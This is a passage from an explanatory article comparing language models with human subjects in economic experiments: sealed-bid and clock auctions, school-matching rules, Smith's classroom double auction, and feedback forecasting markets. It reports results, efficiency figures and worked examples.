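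In the example with a value of 60, these fractions give a first-price bid of 49, 23% above the predicted 40, and a second-price bid of 53, 12% below the correct 60. The error is larger in the first-price auction, as it is for people. But with three bidders, anyone who always bids the same fraction of their value will make a larger error in the first-price auction if that fraction is between 80% and 100%. Most people can't be following such a rule, because they bid above their value in second-price auctions. The models' larger first-price error is therefore weak evidence that they find first-price auctions hard for the same reasons people do.

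Zhu and colleagues compared sealed-bid and clock formats in second-price auctions with values up to $49, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Sealed bids were below value by an average of $0.50 to $5.30, depending on the model. With the clock, the averages were $0.10 to $1.20, and all four models improved. Gemma's average error fell the most, from $5.30 to $0.30. The models left the clock auction when the price was near their value, whether or not their written plans stated the correct rule, so the format itself seems to have caused the improvement.

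A simulation can correctly rank the two sealed-bid formats by size of bidding error and still mislead a seller about revenue. In the three-bidder example, theory predicts average revenue of 50 under both rules. People tend to overbid under both, so the seller should expect more than 50 from each. Bidders who always used GPT-4o's average fractions would pay about 62 in the first-price auction but only about 44 in the second-price one.

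### Better bidders and reworded rules

Newer models may be less useful for this purpose. Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose bids in sealed second-price auctions differed from their values by an average of only three cents. That leaves little error for a clock auction to reduce. Sonnet 5 bid exactly its value in sealed-bid auctions, but in clock auctions it dropped out an average of $0.49 away from its value, about one step of the clock. A researcher who used that comparison to predict human behavior would conclude that clock auctions don't reduce bidding errors.

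Capable models can also fail where people don't. In one alternative description of the second-price rule, the highest rival bid sets a bidder's "price to win". The description is based on work by economists who wanted to make the best strategy easier for people to see, but their version did not perform well when they tested it. With this description, Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In 145 of its plans, it correctly derived the equilibrium bid for a first-price auction instead of a second-price one. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini continued to bid their values. A researcher comparing descriptions would have rejected this one after testing it on Sonnet 5 but found no difference with GPT-5.

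The ranking is therefore most reliable for models that make moderate, systematic errors, and a researcher can identify those models only by first comparing them with people. If a model matches people on known formats, that is some reason to trust it on a similar new format, but less reason to trust it on a new description of the rules.

### Matching markets

The same question arises in markets without prices, such as those that assign students to schools. Under deferred acceptance, students rank schools, and each school provisionally accepts its highest-priority applicants. Rejected students apply to their next choice, until there are no more rejections. A student can't gain by misstating their preferences, but in a recent human experiment only 45% to 55% of participants reported truthfully. The rate was 65% to 70% under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, a modified version in which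 a false ranking can sometimes benefit the student.

Hoshino and colleagues predicted that language models would follow theory more closely than people, making them more truthful than people under the original rule and less truthful under the modified one. The models were substantially more truthful than people under both. They also did not always report more truthfully under top trading cycles, a third rule that makes honesty the best policy, than under the modified rule. A formal guarantee that honesty is the best policy is an imperfect guide to how honestly either models or people will report, but the two groups differ widely in how truthful they are.

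Zhu and colleagues then tested a version of deferred acceptance in which students answer a series of yes-or-no questions instead of submitting a full ranking. They knew of no earlier experiment on such a version, with people or with models, and simulations would be most valuable for comparing new designs like this one. The results do not clearly show which version leads to fewer errors. Claude 3.5 Haiku put 6% of school pairs in the wrong order in its full rankings and made errors in 8% of its decisions in the step-by-step version, but these percentages measure different things. GPT-4o made few errors with full rankings and none with yes-or-no questions.

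## The double auction

In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade happens when a bid and an ask meet. Both sides compete, unlike in a sealed-bid auction, where only the buyers do. Most large stock and commodity exchanges use double auctions.

In the games discussed so far, people depart from theory by rejecting unfair offers and overbidding for items, so a model that follows theory too closely looks less human. In a double auction, however, people end up trading close to the theoretical price, and a model that stands in for them has to do the same.

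### Smith's classroom market

In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, Smith (1962) reported ten experiments, most of them with second- and third-year university students. In the first, 11 buyers held cards with reservation prices from $3.25 down to $0.75 in steps of 25 cents, and 11 sellers held cards covering the same range. Each student saw only their own card. At $2.00, six buyers and six sellers were willing to trade, so the competitive equilibrium was six trades at that price.

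Anyone could raise a hand and call out a price, and anyone on the other side of the market could accept it. The buyer and seller then dropped out until the next round. A round lasted five to ten minutes and ended with one or two calls for final offers, after which everyone started again with the same card. Smith didn't pay the students. He told them to think of the difference between the trade price and the price on their card as profit, but also to trade at the card price rather than not trade at all.

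To measure how close the prices came to equilibrium, Smith used a "coefficient of convergence", alpha:

α = 100 × σ₀ / P₀

Here *P₀* is the equilibrium price and *σ₀* is the standard deviation of the trading prices around *P₀*, not around their own average. Suppose the equilibrium price is $2.00 and three trades take place at $1.80, $2.00 and $2.30. These prices differ from *P₀* by 20, 0 and 30 cents. The square root of the average squared difference is about 21 cents, so alpha is 10.4.

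Alpha is therefore high if prices are scattered, and also if everyone trades at the same wrong price. In Smith's first round it was 11.8, mostly because prices were too low. The average price was $1.80, and alpha would have been 10 if every trade had been at that price. By the fifth round, the average was $2.03 and alpha was 3.5, so a typical trade was 7 cents from equilibrium.

Alpha tended to fall from round to round in every experiment except the eighth, in which only sellers could call out prices for the first four rounds. Its level varied a lot with the supply and demand Smith chose and with the participants. First-round values ranged from 2.0, in a graduate class in economic theory, to 53.8.

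### The gains from trade

Calculating allocative efficiency in this market requires the largest possible total gain. Pairing the highest-value buyer with the lowest-cost seller, then the next two, and so on, gives gains of $2.50, $2.00, $1.50, $1.00 and $0.50. The sixth buyer and seller both have a reservation price of $2.00, so they gain nothing by trading. The maximum is therefore $7.50 a round, and five trades can be enough to reach it.

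Smith did not report efficiency, but his counts of who traded put limits on it. In the fifth round, all six buyers with cards at or above $2.00 traded with all six sellers with cards at or below $2.00, and nobody else traded, so efficiency was 100%. The fourth round had seven trades, which included one buyer with a card below $2.00 and one seller with a card above it. This reduced the total gains from trade by at least 50 cents, so efficiency was at most 93%. In each of the first three rounds, only five of those six buyers and five of those six sellers traded. Efficiency was between 67%, if the two who missed out had the most to gain, and 100%, if they held $2.00 cards.

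### Models in Smith's market

Jia and Yuan (2024) were the first to rerun this experiment with a language model, in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*. They gave each of the 22 cards to a separate session of ChatGPT-4 and ran one market of five rounds. Alpha in the five rounds was 4.2, 20.0, 11.3, 11.8 and 2.7. They concluded that the model could not reach equilibrium because, unlike people, it did not adapt to earlier rounds.

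The final alpha was lower than Smith's, and the simulated subjects made exactly six trades in four of the five rounds. But alpha jumped around between rounds. This may be because the simulated subjects don't learn, or it may just be chance, and one run is not enough to tell which.

Struski and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with ten runs for each of three single-model markets. The models were GPT-5.4, its smaller version GPT-5.4 mini, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from the first half of that year or earlier, with the temperature at 1. The reservation prices were the same as Smith's. This is how alpha developed, with each model's figures averaged over its ten runs:

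| Traders | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (one session) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6 | 18.2 | 12.6 | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 22.1 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 20.6 | 25.7 | 20.9 | 28.1 |

Only GPT-5.4 mini showed the human pattern, in which alpha falls sharply and mostly stays down. Its final alpha was about the same as the starting alpha of Smith's students. GPT-5.4's alpha fell slightly and unevenly, and Gemini's ended higher than it started.

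The number of trades and the average price were as follows:

| Traders | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (one session) | 5 at $1.80 | 5 at $1.86 | 5 at $2.02 | 7 at $2.03 | 6 at $2.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 at $2.33 | 5.7 at $2.29 | 5.7 at $2.20 | 5.8 at $2.19 | 6.2 at $2.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 at $2.00 | 3.8 at $1.87 | 3.0 at $1.96 | 2.2 at $2.13 | 3.5 at $1.82 |
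| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 at $1.94 | 4.6 at $2.26 | 3.9 at $2.18 | 3.3 at $2.26 | 4.1 at $2.24 |

An average price can be a poor summary of trading. In GPT-5.4's first round, the mean was exactly $2.00, but a typical trade was about 40 cents away from it (an alpha of 20.1), and fewer than half of the expected trades took place.

Efficiency followed from who traded and how often:

| Traders | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
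| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 86% | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 59% | 56% | 36% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 70% | 66% | 58% | 72% |

GPT-5.4's worst round realised $2.70 of the $7.50 available, or 36%. Missing trades explain only part of the $4.80 shortfall. Two trades among the four best-placed traders would have produced $4.50, so the copies that did trade were often not the ones with the most to gain. GPT-5.4 mini made nearly the right number of trades, so most of its losses must have come from the wrong traders taking part.

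### One cent at a time

The rules of a round help explain why GPT-5.4 traded so little. In each turn, one randomly chosen trader who has not yet traded may post a price. A bid has no effect unless it is higher than the best standing bid. A higher bid becomes the new best bid, but if it reaches the best standing ask, the buyer gets the item at the ask price instead. The same rules apply to sellers in reverse. A round lasts at most 300 turns.

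The first trader usually posts a price that would give it a good profit. After that, nearly all improvements are exactly one cent. This makes sense for a single trader, because one cent is enough to become the best offer and gives away as little profit as possible. But the next trader on the same side then does the same.

Suppose the best bid is $1.85 and the best ask is $2.60. If each successful offer narrows the gap by one cent, closing it takes 75 offers, a quarter of the round. Some turns also go to traders who cannot improve on the standing price without making a loss. If every trade took this many offers, the market would complete at most four trades per round. GPT-5.4 averaged between 2.2 and 3.8.

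A buyer with a reservation price of $3.00 could stop waiting, buy at $2.60 and earn 40 cents. GPT-5.4 rarely did this, so many of its traders earned nothing.

Gemini's traders accepted gaps of about 50 cents between bid and ask, which avoided the delay but scattered the prices. If the best bid is $1.75 and the best ask is $2.25, a buyer who accepts the ask pays $2.25 and a seller who accepts the bid receives $1.75. Both prices are 25 cents from equilibrium, and the price of the trade depends on which trader the program happens to pick. This probably explains part of Gemini's high alpha, but not why its traders completed fewer trades in later rounds than in the first.

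The researchers could read the written reasoning of only one of the three models, Gemini. Its traders used words such as "maximize" and "increment" more often when they improved their offers in small steps, and words such as "secure", "guarantee" and "waiting" more often when they closed a deal. Struski and colleagues read this as a shift from protecting profit to making sure of a trade, but they treat it only as a hint, since the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the decision.

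The first offer in a market also had a lasting influence. Opening offers from the side that moved first varied widely, while those from the other side clustered around the price already offered. This pattern was extreme with GPT-5.4. If a seller opened the market, the first buyer to respond almost always bid its full reservation price, leaving itself no profit, and sellers did the same when a buyer had opened. The rules didn't require this, since a trader whose first offer fails can make a better one later. This behaviour would help explain how GPT-5.4's average price could be close to $2.00 while individual prices were far from it, because some markets start out favouring sellers and others buyers, and the two cancel out across ten runs.

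Copies of GPT-5.4 mini behaved differently depending on their role. More than 90% of the sellers' improvements were one cent, while nearly 40% of the buyers' were larger than 25 cents. Buyers also accepted gaps of about 25 cents, but sellers mostly waited for the gap to close. Sellers posted about three times as many offers as buyers, and a much smaller share of the sellers' offers led to a trade. Because supply and demand in this market are mirror images, the difference has to come from the model. Prices stayed above $2.00 in all five rounds, which is consistent with this difference. In a market of this kind, such prices don't necessarily mean that the sellers were colluding.

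*Competitive market behavior* (Ikica et al., 2023) reports on 104 double auctions with more than 1,700 human subjects. It found that buyers are more aggressive than sellers at first, so prices usually start below equilibrium. Smith's students, who began at $1.80, fit this pattern. GPT-5.4 mini comes closest to people on alpha and the number of trades, but its prices approach equilibrium from above.

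### Is the comparison fair?

The human row in these tables comes from a single session in a Purdue classroom. The general finding that people converge does not depend on that session, since Ikica and colleagues also saw convergence within a handful of rounds. But the exact values of alpha do depend on it, and they may overstate how closely people converge.

MobLab, the teaching platform that supplied much of the human data on the ultimatum game, also runs double auctions. Over about 9,000 rounds in classrooms around the world, alpha averaged about 28 and efficiency about 82%. Supply and demand in these markets differed from Smith's, and most classes played only one or two rounds, but the results still suggest that an alpha of 20 or 25 is ordinary for beginners. GPT-5.4 mini, with an alpha of 27.6 in its first round and an efficiency of 79%, looks more like a typical MobLab class than like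 Smith's students.

The two larger models match the classroom data less well. Students made roughly 10% fewer trades than theory predicts, whereas GPT-5.4 made about half as many as predicted. Prices in human markets settle with practice, but prices in Gemini's markets did not. GPT-5.4's low number of trades and Gemini's lack of improvement are therefore better evidence that these models differ from people than the level of alpha is.

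The way the rounds ended may explain some of the missing trades. Smith's students could tell that time was passing and heard a call for final offers. The simulated subjects read only that a round would end when nobody could improve on an offer or when the market reached "a cap on orders", with no number given. A trader that doesn't know when the market will close has less reason to hurry. Jia and Yuan did issue final calls, up to three per round, and their older model made about as many trades as theory predicts. The two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the final calls, but adding such calls is an obvious next step.

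However, from the second round on, a trader could have worked out when the previous round had stopped, because every line of the market history in the prompt gave the round and turn number. GPT-5.4's trades went from 2.6 to 3.8, 3.0, 2.2 and 3.5, so the group doesn't seem to have been learning to trade before the deadline.

Struski and colleagues accept that a higher cap might have produced more trades, but reply that speed matters because a market loses gains from trade while it is away from equilibrium. This is a good answer for a test of whether language models can trade on an exchange, but less convincing for a test of whether they behave like people, because it is unclear how many minutes of spoken bidding 300 turns correspond to.

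The instructions differed too. Smith told his students to trade at their reservation price rather than not trade at all. The prompt for the simulated buyers contained instructions to buy at the lowest possible price and maximise their profit, but none on how to weigh a bigger profit against the risk of not trading. Holding out for a lower price is one way to follow those instructions, but a poor one, because a buyer who doesn't trade in a round earns nothing from it.

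People also respond to this kind of detail. In Smith's fourth experiment, every seller had a reservation price of $3.10, which was also the equilibrium price. The students wouldn't sell for no profit, and the price settled about 20 cents above equilibrium. Smith then ran the same market with real money, paying each trader's profit plus 5 cents for every trade. By the third round, all trades took place at $3.10. The extra five cents removed a failure to converge that had seemed to be a property of the market. A sentence in the prompt that rewards completing a trade might do the same for GPT-5.4. Until somebody tries it, the low number of trades is a result only for GPT-5.4 with this prompt.

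In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) shows how much trading rules alone can affect market outcomes. He placed copies of four models in markets with four buyers and four sellers, and varied the rules while keeping the values and costs the same. In his double auction, each trader had one turn per round, in which it could accept an offer, post one or pass. This ruled out long sequences of one-cent steps. Efficiency was 89% with GPT-5, 81% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 80% with GPT-5 mini and 35% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a call market, where everyone submits one sealed price and the program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, Gemini's efficiency was 100%.

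The larger GPT model did better than the smaller one in this double auction, the reverse of what Struski and colleagues found, though they warned that their study was not designed to test the effect of size. Chupilkin has no human results to compare with, so we cannot tell from his market which model is more like people. But a researcher who had tested Gemini under only one of his sets of rules would have misjudged how well it trades.

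### Traders that choose at random

Even 100% efficiency would be weak evidence that a simulated market works like a human one. Gode and Sunder (1993) showed this by replacing human traders with "zero-intelligence" programs, which pick their prices at random.

*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes the set-up, in which each market had twelve traders. The traders were graduate business students in some markets and programs in others. The programs drew whole numbers between 1 and 200, each equally likely, as their prices. They had no memory and ignored everything that happened in the market. One version could post any price, even one that would lose it money, while the other could not bid above its value or ask for less than its cost.

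Markets of random traders who could make losses were about 90% efficient. Banning losses raised efficiency to about 99%, the same as among the students. With GPT-5.4, efficiency in Smith's market was 36% to 67%. The two markets had different supply and demand, so the figures are not directly comparable, but random traders appear to be a better substitute for people than GPT-5.4 if efficiency is the only test.

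Random traders succeed at the point where GPT-5.4 gets stuck. Suppose a buyer with a reservation price of $2.75 faces an ask of $2.25. If the buyer bids a random amount between zero and $2.75, with every price equally likely, each bid has an 18% chance of reaching the ask and producing a trade. The buyer will probably trade within four turns, whereas a trader who raises the bid by a cent at a time may need dozens of turns.

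Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its rules and not from the traders' motivation or intelligence. Gjerstad and Shachat dispute this in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. They argue that the efficiency came mostly from Gode and Sunder's ban on trading at a loss, which no real market could enforce because its operators don't know what an item is worth to a buyer. In a real market, the traders themselves refuse to trade at a loss, which is already a form of rationality.

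This objection seems right, and it makes high efficiency even less informative about language models. Struski and colleagues used a program that allowed traders to make a loss, but they instructed each trader in the prompt never to trade beyond its reservation price. Models that obey this instruction and otherwise pick prices at random might still reach high efficiency.

Markets of random traders also need many chances to draw new prices to be highly efficient. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes the assumption that traders can keep redrawing, and finds that avoiding losses is then not enough for high efficiency. Learning improves efficiency a great deal in this setting, though it makes little difference when traders can redraw. The number of turns in a simulated market therefore matters, whether the traders are random programs or language models.

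Prices distinguish people from random traders much more clearly than efficiency does. Gode and Sunder reported that prices converged in the random markets too, but Gjerstad and Shachat reran the simulations and found that prices swung widely in every round. The median standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with random traders and 1.70 with people. Sunder (2023) later wrote in *The importance of structural rationality* that some market outcomes are robust to the intelligence of the traders while others are sensitive to it. Alpha and its fall over the rounds are sensitive to it, so they are a better test of simulated subjects than efficiency.

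A trader can still pass this test without being human-like. Gjerstad and Shachat also describe a short program that tracks which bids and asks other traders have accepted, estimates each possible price's chance of success, and posts the price with the highest expected profit. Its median standard deviation was 1.74, almost the same as for people.

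## Forecasting prices when forecasts move the price

In a forecasting market, participants only predict the next price and a computer program trades for them, whereas traders in a double auction choose their own bids and asks. The program turns the forecasts into demand and supply, calculates the price and shows it to the participants, who then forecast again. Hommes (2011), a survey of such experiments, explains that this design gives clean data on expectations because the program handles every other decision.

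Participants in these experiments predict a price that depends on their own predictions. In *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009) tested whether markets behave differently when high forecasts push the price up than when they push it down. In each market, six people forecast the price of a product for 50 rounds.

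In some markets, the participants advised traders who buy the product and resell it a round later. A high forecast leads these traders to buy more, which raises the price. This positive feedback is typical of shares and housing. In the other markets, the participants advised importers. A high forecast leads importers to bring in more of the product, and the extra supply lowers the price. This negative feedback is typical of crops and other perishable goods.

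The instructions explained this in words, without equations. Participants saw past prices, their own past forecasts and their earnings, but not what the others had forecast. A perfect forecast earned half a euro. The payment fell with the square of the error, so a forecast off by 3.5 earned 75% of the maximum, and one off by 7 or more earned nothing.

### Two markets with the same equilibrium

The program set the price *p* from the average forecast *f̄*:

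Positive feedback: p = (20/21)(f̄ + 3) + ε

Negative feedback: p = (20/21)(123 − f̄) + ε

Here *ε* is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the average forecast is 60, both rules give a price of 60 plus *ε*. Under rational expectations, everyone would forecast 60 in both markets.

Suppose the average forecast is 50 instead. Without the noise, the price is about 50.5 under positive feedback and 69.5 under negative feedback. If everyone then forecasts that the last price will repeat, the market continues like this:

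| Round | Positive feedback | Negative feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.5 | 69.5 |
| 2 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| 3 | 51.4 | 68.6 |
| 4 | 51.8 | 51.8 |

The distance from 60 shrinks by about 5% a round in both markets, so the equations alone don't make one market more stable than the other. The markets differ in what forecasters earn. Under positive feedback, their forecasts are off by about half a point and they collect more than 99% of the maximum payment, so they have little reason to change. Under negative feedback, their forecasts are off by almost 20 points and they earn nothing until they try something else.

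Trend following also works only in the positive-feedback market. If the price has risen from 50 to 52 and everyone forecasts 54, positive feedback produces a price of 54.3, close to the forecast. The market can therefore drift away from 60 while its forecasters do well. With negative feedback, the same forecast produces a price of 65.7, and any shared forecast far from 60 will have a large error.

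### What people did

The experiment was run in Amsterdam in 2003 with 78 participants, mostly students. *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004), an early account of it, describes six groups with negative feedback and seven with positive feedback. Under negative feedback, prices jumped around at first but settled near 60, in most groups well before the tenth round. Under positive feedback, prices mostly swung slowly around 60, and in two groups they tended to stay above 60.

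Hommes reports that under positive feedback, people's forecasts converged within two or three rounds, but on the wrong price. Under negative feedback, convergence took about ten rounds, and by then the price was close to 60.

Heemeijer and colleagues discarded the opening rounds and tested whether average prices were consistent with rational expectations over many stretches of the experiment. They rejected rational expectations in 98.5% of the tests under positive feedback and 7% under negative feedback. Yet nearly all participants in both kinds of market earned close to the maximum, so the positive-feedback groups lost very little by not finding the equilibrium.

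### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as forecasters

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who include Cars Hommes from the original team, ran both markets with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and April 2024. Each was a single-model market with six simulated subjects. The instructions stayed close to the human ones, with an added request to give a reason of 30 to 50 words before each forecast. With a memory of three rounds and a temperature of 1, the results compare with people's as follows:

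| Forecasters | Negative feedback | Positive feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | Settle near 60 within about 10 rounds | Slow swings, which die out in some groups but not in others |
| GPT-3.5 | Settles after about 25 rounds | Large swings, slower than people's, without settling |
| GPT-4 | Settles after 10 to 15 rounds | Settles quickly, slightly above 60 |

Both models reproduced the main finding from experiments with people, that prices behave differently under the two kinds of feedback. Neither went straight to 60, as a model that had memorised the published solution might have done.

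GPT-4's price could stay slightly too high under positive feedback because forecasters lose very little of their payment when it does. The average forecast has to be 65.25 to hold the price at 65, and an error of 0.25 reduces a forecaster's payment by only about 0.1%.

GPT-4 is closer to people than GPT-3.5 is under negative feedback, but neither is clearly closer under positive feedback, where human groups produced two different outcomes under the same rules. GPT-3.5 resembles the groups that kept swinging, and GPT-4 resembles those that settled a little above 60.

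### Memory and temperature

The researchers tried every combination of three memory lengths (one, three and five rounds) and three temperatures (0.3, 0.7 and 1). Memory had the larger effect. With a memory of three or five rounds, GPT-4's prices settled in both markets, and under negative feedback they settled within 15 rounds even at low temperature. With a memory of one round, they didn't settle in either market. Higher temperatures seemed to make behaviour somewhat more human, but this effect was less consistent.

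The importance of memory is surprising because the memory setting changed only how many of its own past explanations a simulated subject saw. GPT-4 saw the same numbers at every setting but failed to settle when it could see just one explanation. Perhaps seeing several failed explanations in a row helps it abandon a bad approach, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Since the researchers didn't try a memory of two, the threshold could be two rounds or three. They recommend at least three.

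### A forecasting rule for each participant

Similar prices can come from different ways of forecasting, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also estimated how each person and each simulated subject forecast. They used a rule from the original study, known as a first-order rule because it looks back only one step:

fₜ = α₁pₜ₋₁ + α₂fₜ₋₁ + (1 − α₁ − α₂) × 60 + β(pₜ₋₁ − pₜ₋₂) + error

The forecast *fₜ* is a weighted average of the last price, the forecaster's own last forecast and 60, with weights *α₁*, *α₂* and 1 − *α₁* − *α₂*, plus *β* times the last price change. A forecaster with a positive *β* expects the trend to continue, and one with a negative *β* expects it to reverse. Participants didn't know that 60 was the equilibrium, so a large weight on it only means that their forecasts stayed near that number.

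Suppose the last price was 70, the price before it was 66, and the forecaster's last forecast was 68. Different coefficients then give different forecasts:

| Type of forecaster | α₁ | α₂ | β | Next forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always expects the equilibrium price | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Repeats own last forecast ("obstinate") | 0 | 1 | 0 | 68 |
| Adjusts halfway to the last price ("adaptive") | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 69 |
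| Repeats the last price ("naive") | 1 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Starts from the last price and adds two-thirds of the change | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 72.7 |

The researchers estimated the coefficients with a separate regression for each forecaster, removing one at a time any coefficient they couldn't distinguish from zero. They left out the opening rounds, until at least four of the six forecasts were within 5% of the price.

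People's *β* averaged 0.67 under positive feedback and 0 under negative feedback, and GPT-4's was close to both figures. GPT-3.5's was also near zero under negative feedback, but under positive feedback it was higher than people's and seemed to rise with more memory and higher temperatures. When GPT-4 had a memory of one round, its forecasts under negative feedback never came close enough to the price for the researchers to estimate *β*.

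The match at zero is the weaker of the two because, once a negative-feedback market has settled, only noise moves the price. There is then no trend to follow, so the procedure will tend to set *β* to zero for almost any forecaster. The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the estimates with the opening rounds included, and the results were broadly similar.

The match at 0.67 is more informative, but it is a poor guide to how much a market will swing. Suppose all six forecasters start from the last price and add *β* times the last change, and the first two prices under positive feedback are 50 and 50.5. If *β* is 0.67, the price climbs to within one point of 60 after about 14 rounds and stays there. If *β* is 1, the price overshoots, peaks near 67 and then falls to about 55 before turning again.

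This fits the two models well, since GPT-4's trend-following coefficient matched the human average of 0.67 and its prices settled, while GPT-3.5 followed trends more strongly and its prices swung. The human average combines groups whose prices settled with groups whose prices didn't, so a simulation that gives every forecaster the average coefficient would miss the groups that didn't settle.

### How much the forecasters differ

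The estimated coefficients varied more among people than among copies of either model. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues show this in a plot with one point per forecaster, but don't quantify the difference. Under positive feedback, the human points form two clusters, one of trend followers who start from the last price and one of people who adjust more gradually. The models had no equivalent of the trend-following cluster. In *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*, Lin, Sun and Yan (2025) simulated a survey on inflation and unemployment and also found less variety among the agents than among people.

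The paper's account of the models' strategies under negative feedback is inconsistent. The results section describes all the simulated subjects as naive, but the discussion describes them as less naive and more obstinate than people. They can't have been purely naive from the start. If everyone had simply forecast the last price, a price that began 10 away from equilibrium would still be almost 5 away after 15 rounds, but GPT-4's market had settled by then.

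People in the same group also differed little from each other. Heemeijer and colleagues split the squared forecast errors into a part shared by the whole group and a part due to disagreement within it. The shared part averaged more than 60% of the total in both kinds of market, although nobody could see anyone else's forecasts. Models that make the same errors as each other are therefore reproducing a real pattern in human forecasts, even if they exaggerate it.

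That figure leaves out rounds with obvious slips. Including them lowers the shared part to 45% under positive feedback and 55% under negative feedback. Several participants later admitted making mistakes, mostly typing errors. Under positive feedback, a slip can disrupt the market for many rounds because the other participants see a price jump and react to it. Some of the instability in the human markets therefore came from accidents unrelated to how people form expectations, and a simulation without such accidents would be missing a cause of real price swings.

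### A reversal that the stated reasons don't explain

In one positive-feedback market with GPT-3.5, the price rose for a long time and then fell. The researchers call this a bubble, though they set no threshold for the term. They read the model's written reasons from around the peak to see what had ended the rise.

In rounds 36 and 37, all six simulated subjects forecast higher prices. In round 38, the fifth subject forecast a price above the current one but below its own previous forecast, and the rise slowed. In round 39, the sixth subject lowered its forecast by 2.5, and the rise stopped, although the subject's written reason was that the upward trend would continue. In round 41, most of the written reasons were still optimistic, but the forecasts were already falling. Only the third subject explained its lower forecast by the recent fall in prices. The others eventually followed, and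 the price fell until the end of the experiment.

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the mismatch to noise, since a temperature of 1 makes the numbers fairly random. On this reading, the price path looks like a speculative boom and bust, but the turning point came from a random draw and not from a forecaster deciding that the price was too high. A researcher who used the written reasons to explain the crash would find almost no explanation in them.

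The random draw may not have been essential. Lowering one forecast by 2.5 reduces the average by about 0.4, and the price by about the same amount, so it can stop a rise only if the rise is already slow. The researchers point out that the price equation has no built-in turning point and that a rise can continue for as long as the forecasts are high enough to sustain it. But the further the price rises above 60, the further the average forecast must exceed it to keep it from falling. The average forecast has to be 81 to hold the price at 80, and 102 to hold it at 100. Forecasters who only add the last change will eventually fall short, and the price will turn without anyone changing how they forecast. The example with *β* = 1 reverses in this way, with no noise.

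The same could be true of people, so the reversal doesn't clearly count for or against GPT-3.5 as a substitute. But it shows that a written reason is poor evidence of what produced a forecast.

### Settings chosen to match people

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues illustrate their results with a memory of three and a temperature of 1 because this combination seemed to match the human markets best. This changes what the match means. It shows that GPT-4 can behave like people at some setting, which is a weaker claim than that it does behave like people. Someone who had tried only a memory of one round would have reported that GPT-4's markets never settle.

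Simulation is attractive as a way to predict how people would behave in a market that nobody has tested. The problem is most serious in that case, because no human results exist to guide the choice of settings. A fairer test would be to choose the settings using one experiment and apply them unchanged to another.

The tuning here was fairly light. There were only nine combinations of settings, and the same settings are recommended for both kinds of market. The contrast in trend following appeared at most of the settings, so it doesn't depend on picking the right one. Whether the price settles, and how long it takes, depend much more on the settings.

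A much simpler program has already passed something like the fairer test. Hommes describes one in which simulated forecasters gradually switch to whichever of four forecasting rules have recently made the smallest errors. Under negative feedback, more than 90% of them adopt the adaptive rule within 20 rounds, and the price settles. Under positive feedback, more than 75% follow a strong trend rule after 15 rounds, and the price swings. The program matched the human prices in both markets using the same parameter values as in an earlier asset-pricing experiment. Reproducing the contrast between the two markets is therefore an easy test for a language model, just as high efficiency was in the double auction.

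Sensitivity to memory may also depend on the model or the market. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) varied both settings for three newer models in a later forecasting experiment with much larger bubbles. Each model kept largely the same type of behaviour, even with no memory of its earlier answers.

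## Fifteen models in a forecasting market that produces bubbles

In the positive-feedback market with human subjects, prices swung around 60 or settled near it. *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments* (Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2008) used almost the same price equation, but prices rose to about fifteen times the fundamental value.

Each of their markets had six participants and ran for 50 rounds. The participants acted as advisers to pension funds and forecast the price of a share. They knew that a bank account paid 5% interest a round, that the share paid an average dividend of 3 a round, and that a higher forecast would lead their fund to buy more shares. As before, they did not see the price equation or anyone else's forecasts, and a forecast off by 7 or more earned nothing.

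The program set the price *p* in round *t* from the average forecast *f̄* for the round after it:

pₜ = (f̄ₜ₊₁ + 3) / 1.05

This is the positive-feedback rule from the earlier experiment without the random noise, since 20/21 equals 1/1.05. But participants had to forecast two rounds ahead. In round 10, for example, they knew the prices up to round 9 and forecast the price for round 11.

Suppose the last two prices were 62 and 64, and everyone expects the price to keep rising by the latest change. A participant who forecasts one round ahead adds that change once, and one who forecasts two rounds ahead adds it twice. The price then develops like this:

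| Rounds later | Forecasting one round ahead | Forecasting two rounds ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 65.7 | 67.6 |
| 3 | 68.0 | 85.9 |
| 5 | 68.7 | 145.2 |
| 7 | 67.6 | 336.9 |

The same way of forecasting produces a gentle swing in one market and an explosion in the other.

The upper limit on forecasts was also raised, from 100 in the earlier experiment to 1,000 in this one. Participants found out about the higher limit only if they tried to exceed it. The highest possible price is 1,003/1.05, or about 955, which occurs if all six participants forecast 1,000.

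### Rational and speculative bubbles

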